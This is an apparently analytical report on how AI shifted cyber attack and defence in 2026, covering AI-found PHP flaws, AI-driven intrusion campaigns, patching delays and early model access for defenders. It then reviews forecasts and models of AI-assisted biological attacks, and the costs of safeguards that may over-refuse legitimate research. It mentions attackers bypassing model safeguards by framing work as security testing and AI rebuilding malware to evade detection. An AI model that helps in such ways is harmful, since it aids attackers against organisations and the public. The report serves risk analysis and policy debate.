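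The maintainers released the fix on 21 October. UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* reports that they published it a day early because details had begun to spread online two days before the planned release. Amazon had recorded attempted attacks on its decoy servers about four days before the fix, and Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* says it is unclear how the attackers knew about the bug. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

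The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of damage, because one program can make thousands of attempts. On 24 October the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP language, had seen no successful attack. A few days later the US government confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Researchers had also watched an attack succeed, but only on decoys set up to be easy to attack. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reported no known breaches at the time, though breaches often come to light only weeks or months later.

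The response itself caused disruption and extra work. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the update. Security teams also had to test hundreds of supposed attacks that people had posted online, which were probably written with AI and did not work.

### The case for defenders

Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and they have the designs, test results and records of past faults that an outsider lacks. They can also combine information from many sources. In July 2025 Google's analysts noticed signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not identify it. They passed the signs to Big Sleep, the company's AI system for finding flaws, which located the problem in SQLite, a widely used database program. TechRepublic's *Google's Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit* reports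 that Google stopped the attack before it did any damage.

In May 2026 Google found a zero-day that criminals had developed with AI and planned to use on a large scale. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" this. Both accounts come from the company that built the tools, and nobody can know what the attackers would have achieved. Still, in both accounts defenders found the flaw in time, which they usually fail to do with zero-days.

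Maschmeyer expects AI to favour defence because it is better at detecting than at deceiving. An intruder has to look like a normal user throughout an operation, because a defender needs to notice only one thing out of place. Some evidence on AI attackers fits this. They fall for decoys more often than people do, and GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. Google says that AI attack tools sometimes pursue targets that do not exist, and that they produce traffic and code that investigators can recognise.

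GTG-20006 used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, which is evidence that AI helps attackers. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it in time. The PaperCut attacker took less than two and a half hours in every case where they gained full control, and a school may have nobody watching its network at night. Kutscher found that organisations were the first to detect an intrusion in 52 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 43 percent. But intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11.

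The defenders' greatest advantage is that one repair can protect everyone. Once a team has fixed a flaw, it can copy the fix to other machines with almost no extra work, and attackers can no longer use the flaw against any machine that installs it. Automatic updates remove most of the delay in installing fixes on phones and laptops. Filters can also block attacks before they reach a machine that nobody has updated, as Cloudflare's did during the PHP attacks.

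### The case for attackers

Even when a fix would work on every machine, some machines cannot receive it. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73 percent of PHP installations online were running versions no longer actively supported. Some owners could upgrade, but upgrading can break a website built for the old version.

Old equipment is even harder to replace. In October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets and set some of them to extreme temperatures. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said that most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received fixes. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI, but such devices would be easy targets for an AI system that can search continuously for known flaws.

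Small organisations often lack the staff to act quickly. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 PaperCut servers. GreyNoise attributes this mostly to many schools buying the program, so the figure does not show that the attacker singled them out. At one American high school, the attacker went from the first break-in to full control in seven minutes. An attacker who can run hundreds of agents at once can target a school as well as a bank, so victims that were once not worth the effort may become worth it.

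Even large organisations with enough staff can be slowed by their own procedures. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* contrasts attackers who work within hours with institutions that schedule updates around meetings and maintenance periods. India's cybersecurity agency asks organisations to fix flaws under active attack in internet-facing systems within 12 hours "where feasible". The median patching time is 43 days, which is 86 times as long.

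Some of that caution is justified, because a faulty update can halt a factory or a hospital system. Eurasia Review suggests that organisations agree in advance on temporary restrictions, such as cutting off remote access, that staff can impose at once while they test the fix. Systems would then be exposed for less time, and nobody would have to install an untested update.

Attackers also need less skill than before. ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit for authorised security tests, appeared online in July 2026. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies kept circulating. In November, the FBI warned that attackers with "minimal technical expertise" could use it to run complex campaigns, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Most of the attackers' installations used cheap Chinese models, partly because those models showed no visible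 safeguards when a user described the work as security testing.

### Two lists of arguments

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence and nine that it favours attack. Some are nearly opposites, and there is evidence for both sides in the events of 2026.

| For defence | For attack | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers must get through every defence | Attackers need only one success | The PaperCut attacker entered 395 organisations but fully controlled 12 |
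| An attack takes time | Attackers choose when to strike | Preparing the PaperCut attack took under four hours |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Targets are easy to find | AI attack tools are noisy, but one attacker listed 1,005 targets in under two hours |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defence has more bureaucracy | Rival companies worked together to fix PHP, but many websites had not updated |
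| Defence can recover from damage | Defence has to be reliable | Britain took 32 services offline to install a fix |

AI weakens some of these arguments for optimism more than others. The argument that attacks take time is weaker now than when comparing two versions of a program took days. AI does less to weaken the argument that an intruder must get through several barriers, provided that an organisation has built several. In the PaperCut campaign, a firewall stopped an AI attacker just as it might have stopped a person.

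Andrew Lohn, who wrote the study, concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer, and calls his assessments preliminary. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he works, says in its summary that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and methods of attack. The patching figures suggest that many organisations were failing to keep up even before AI sped up these discoveries.

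AI also gives defenders more to protect. CSET expects AI to make computer systems larger and more complex, and notes that AI components are often vulnerable themselves. An assistant that can read all of a company's files is useful to the company's staff, but also to an attacker who takes control of it.

### Attackers first, defenders later

The two cases could both be right if attackers gain first and defenders later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of two sides searching the same software. Several teams using AI found the PHP flaws independently, which suggests that attackers and defenders with similar tools would often find the same flaws.

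Jake Williams, a security specialist at Hunter Strategy, expects more old flaws to surface but says "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If so, the rate of discovery should eventually fall, at least in software that changes slowly. But new code brings new flaws, and AI now writes a lot of code.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also leaves out the time users take to install fixes. If an organisation can install 10 fixes a week and 15 arrive, it has a backlog of 100 after 20 weeks. A better tool for finding flaws makes the backlog grow faster, even if only defenders have the tool. If the organisation could then install 20 fixes a week, with 15 still arriving, it would clear the backlog of 100 in another 20 weeks.

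The defenders' later advantage therefore depends on AI speeding up repairs as well as discoveries. Abbasi argues that hiring more people to patch by hand cannot close the gap and that software must automate more of the work. His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the growing number of cases supports it. Automatic repair would help little with equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes, so attackers could keep their advantage there until owners replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

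### Giving defenders the strongest models early

Developers can try to shorten the period when attackers have the advantage by giving defenders a strong model before attackers have anything similar. Calif found the PHP flaws through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme of this kind. Anthropic gave one of its models to a limited group so that they could repair long-standing flaws, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

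In the PHP case, defenders had about 11 weeks between the first working attacks and the release of the fix. About 15 people from Wiz, Calif and the PHP project spent several weeks tracing the cause and preparing the fix. Cloudflare switched on its protection about nine hours before the announcement, including for free customers. Without that advance warning, a large share of the internet would have been vulnerable when attack attempts rose into the millions.

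The head start was still imperfect, because attackers were trying the flaws before the fix came out, and an early copy of the repaired code and a video of an attack became public too soon. Two days after the release, Cloudflare reported that PHP's maintainers had disclosed a related flaw that affected even fully updated versions. It is also unclear how much the programme contributed, because Wiz found the problem separately and might have reported it anyway.

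Early access is most useful to people who maintain widely used software, since each of their repairs can protect millions of machines. But many of these people work in small teams. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how there are now more reports of flaws than people can check and how, as a result, some programmes for receiving them have closed, including the one for cURL, a data-transfer tool. For such projects, a stronger model could make matters worse unless it also checks the reports and drafts repairs that a person can quickly approve.

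Defenders' head start over attackers is also shorter than it seems if weaker models are enough for an attack. The PaperCut attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The model was good enough because the fix had already revealed where to look. Keeping the strongest models from attackers may delay the discovery of new flaws, but it does little to protect schools that have not installed recent updates.

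## How much does AI raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack?

No terrorist has caused a deadly epidemic, so researchers cannot estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. They rely instead on surveys and on models that multiply rough estimates together. The median estimates of the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic are roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent, rising to between 0.6 and 1.5 percent if AI could coach amateurs through laboratory work or match the best virologists. Individual answers can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

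### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the largest survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in 2025. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability.

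The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, those yearly chances add up to about 3 percent and 14 percent.

Most respondents expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. This does not mean the risk is now 1.5 percent, because people who think a milestone is years away may assume that many other advances will arrive with it. If it comes early, they may decide that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

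A later survey gives this caution some support. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about 2028 after the o3 result was public, and the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The two surveys are not directly comparable because they had different respondents and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The later question included accidents such as laboratory leaks as well as attacks. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.

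The same people predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 6.6 percent of novices finished the core tasks without AI and 5.2 percent with it. The median superforecaster expected 8 percent without AI and 16 percent with it, and the median virologist expected 30 and 40 percent. Virologists may underrate how hard their work is for a beginner, but only 17 took part, so the gap between the groups could be due to chance. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

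Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a new trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. A simple explanation is that novices account for only part of the danger. If their share of the present risk is s, and only their success rises fivefold, the total risk is multiplied by 1 + 4s. The estimates then imply that s is about a third, with trained people and accidents making up the rest. Obstacles later in the chain cannot explain why the risk rose less than fivefold, because they would lower the risk before and after by the same proportion.

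The median expert in the 2025 survey put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4 percent if two measures were also in place. Together, the measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the increase from AI. The first is to keep the leading models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their safeguards. The second is to legally require DNA suppliers in major economies to screen customers and orders. Neither is fully in place, since open-weight models follow the closed ones within months and American screening rules do not cover every buyer.

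Forecasts of larger disasters have varied more between groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses earlier estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of the world's population by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 1.5 percent and biosecurity experts put it at 8 percent, but there were only 14 of these experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. This is consistent with the much lower figures for epidemics, because the threshold is lower and the question included accidents. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks,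 and mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti built an estimate from separate parts, so readers can see the assumptions behind it, which they can't do with a survey answer. The model covers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a virus. The table gives its central estimates, assuming no further help from AI. Each figure in the last row is the product of the figures above it and a 20 percent chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

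| | Biologists with a PhD and laboratory training | People with a science or engineering degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would not be caught or otherwise stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
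| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The total is about 0.16 percent a year. Righetti's simulation, which varies each input across a plausible range, gives 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. (Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the report elsewhere treats these figures as success rates.)

Righetti then imagines an AI system that can coach people in laboratory work and planning. In a trial, it would enable an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and judges would rate the attack plans it helped to write as satisfactory. The number of people able to do the work would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, to 1.05 percent, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. Expected deaths would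 rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1 percent before the change and 0.6 percent after it. This is only weak confirmation, because they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering. They also disagreed strongly. On some inputs, one reviewer's entire plausible range lay above another's, and the group was split over whether any known design could cause an epidemic.

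Researchers have built similar models for computer attacks, where there is more data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how experts can link a benchmark score to each part of a risk model, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success. A simulation then combines their estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method and separates three effects of AI: more attacks, a higher chance of success, and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Righetti's model does not include the last effect because it does not vary the target.

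Forecasts of cybercrime usually estimate financial losses. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. These figures are of little use for estimating deaths, since most such losses come from fraud and theft.

### Many novices or a few experts

Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about trained people than about novices. A virologist who has a grievance and uses an AI system is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm. Righetti instead concentrates on non-experts, because experts may already be able to do the work, so AI would change less for them.

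Both views can be right, because the most dangerous people need not be the ones AI helps most. In Righetti's model, trained biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people considered but account for about three-quarters of the present risk. The next table uses the same central estimates to show how the risk changes when different groups benefit from AI.

| Who benefits from AI | Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
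|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0.16% |
| Trained biologists | Laboratory success doubles | 0.28% |
| Everyone else | Laboratory success doubles | 0.20% |
| Everyone else | Laboratory success rises 10- to 11-fold | 0.57% |
| All groups | Biologists' success doubles and everyone else's rises 10- to 11-fold | 0.69% |
| All groups | The same, and non-biologists become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

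Doubling trained biologists' chance of success adds three times as much risk as doubling everyone else's, so a modest gain matters most among people who already have skill. But biologists who start with a 20 percent chance can improve fivefold at most, while graduates who start at 1 percent could improve a hundredfold. If AI gave novices very large gains, they would become the main danger because there are so many of them.

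Whether AI makes non-biologists more willing to try matters almost as much. The last two rows differ only in this assumption, which accounts for nearly half of the total increase. Righetti reasons that people may be more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. This is plausible, but no uplift trial measures it, and researchers would find it almost impossible to run one that did.

The laboratory trial provides a rough check on how much AI helps novices. The upper end of its confidence interval is a 2.62-fold increase in their success. If that increase applied to everyone except trained biologists, the yearly chance of an attack in the model would rise from 0.16 to about 0.23 percent. The trial did not test newer AI systems or trained biologists, who account for most of the present risk in the model.

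The model also assumes that a novice's attack would be as likely to cause an epidemic as an expert's. Several reviewers disagreed. If experts also chose and prepared their weapons better, they would account for more of the risk than the table shows.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics had good reason to call the early evidence weak. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the studies published up to then in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). In one from 2023, groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies that did have such a group found no statistically significant benefit from AI, apart from a "minor uplift" that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 without full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded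 that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the methods still holds, but their conclusion was about models that are now several generations old. Since then, novices with AI have done much better on computer-based biology tasks, though the evidence from real laboratories is still closer to the sceptics' position. Peppin and colleagues also asked researchers to study the whole chain of an attack instead of only access to information, which is roughly what Righetti's model is meant to do.

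A second argument is that past programmes failed because they lacked skill and organisation, which a chatbot cannot supply. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, people have rarely turned scientific theory into a working biological weapon, and no deliberate use of disease has had a major effect on a conflict.

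Others reply that AI might help with organisation too. Most tests measure whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. Anterola and colleagues argue that automated laboratories and better design tools may turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help solve. These replies weaken the sceptics' argument more for the future than for the present. Even with AI's help, a group such as Aum Shinrikyo would have had to recognise its mistakes and follow good advice, and no trial has tested whether AI can get a group to do that over several years.

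Sceptics also point out that very few people want such weapons. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. He fears that many people would use such a weapon if it were easy to get, and thinks most of today's experts would not want one. Righetti's estimates show how this could be true even if intent is very rare. At a rate of 0.3 attempts per million people a year, 150,000 trained biologists would make one attempt about every 22 years, so a long record without attacks is unsurprising. If everyone else in the model gained the same ability, they would make between two and three attempts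 a year, even at their much lower rates. But the rates are guesses, and if the true rates were ten times lower, there would be a tenth as many attempts.

Sceptics such as Cross and Carus argue that whether a state builds biological weapons depends more on motive than on technology. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon lead many governments to build them, but it has little bearing on lone attackers. AI could also change a government's motives, for example by making a weapon seem more useful in war, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

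CSET's *AI and Biorisk* notes that people can cause biological harm without AI, and warns that attention to AI may distract from basic gaps in biosecurity. That is a sound argument about where to spend money, but it does not show that AI adds little risk. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that measures including both AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders would remove most of the increase in risk.

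### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers faced the same choice in 2025. OpenAI first applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution, saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the models were dangerous. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

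The case for caution rests on the size of the possible harm. In Righetti's model, an AI coach would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a developer thought there was a 10 percent chance that its AI was such a coach, the expected increase would be 1,200 deaths a year, and safeguards that prevented half of it would save 600 lives. The developer could therefore reasonably add safeguards even while believing that its AI was probably harmless. However, this calculation attributes the whole increase to one AI, and safeguards would save fewer lives if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

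Safeguards can also do a lot of harm. As an invented example, if they delayed by one month a treatment that saves 20,000 lives a year, about 1,700 people would die, nearly as many as the safeguards would save in three years. Nobody has measured how much research the safeguards delay, so developers are weighing a harm and a benefit that are both poorly known.

Developers may also never be able to show that a capable model falls outside the "cannot rule out" standard. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study real weapons work risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, so they use harmless substitute tasks. Much of the relevant information is secret. Even the large laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. A developer that waits for proof of safety before loosening its safeguards may therefore keep them indefinitely, however much they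 hinder researchers.

The burden of safeguards also falls unevenly. According to Bengio and colleagues, one survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. A chatbot may refuse to answer a student's virology question while a specialist downloads a design tool that has no safeguards. Fixing this would mean restricting tools that many scientists rely on.

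Manheim and Righetti differ on how much of AI models' usefulness to give up for safety. Manheim would leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data, and suspects the loss to research would be worth it. Righetti calls for "action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards to compulsory seat belts, which made cars safer without banning them. Righetti's approach fits the evidence better for closed models, because their developers can adjust safeguards as they learn more. The case for Manheim's approach is stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

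### The assessment of the International AI Safety Report

In their 2026 report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems can give detailed help relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and match or exceed experts on many written tests. They do not put a number on the overall risk, and they find "substantial uncertainty" about how much these abilities raise it, given the practical obstacles that remain.

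They described the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. Early studies had found little or no effect, while newer ones suggested that AI could help substantially more than the internet alone. They wanted larger studies to confirm this, and mentioned a trial whose results were not yet available, probably the one by Hong and colleagues. That trial did not confirm a substantial benefit, so they would probably be more cautious on this point today.

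They found that AI had mostly sped up or expanded existing methods of computer attack. They could not tell whether it had made attacks more frequent, because better detection would also raise the count. The campaigns of late 2026 are stronger evidence than they had that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks, but it is still hard to separate a rise in attacks from better detection.
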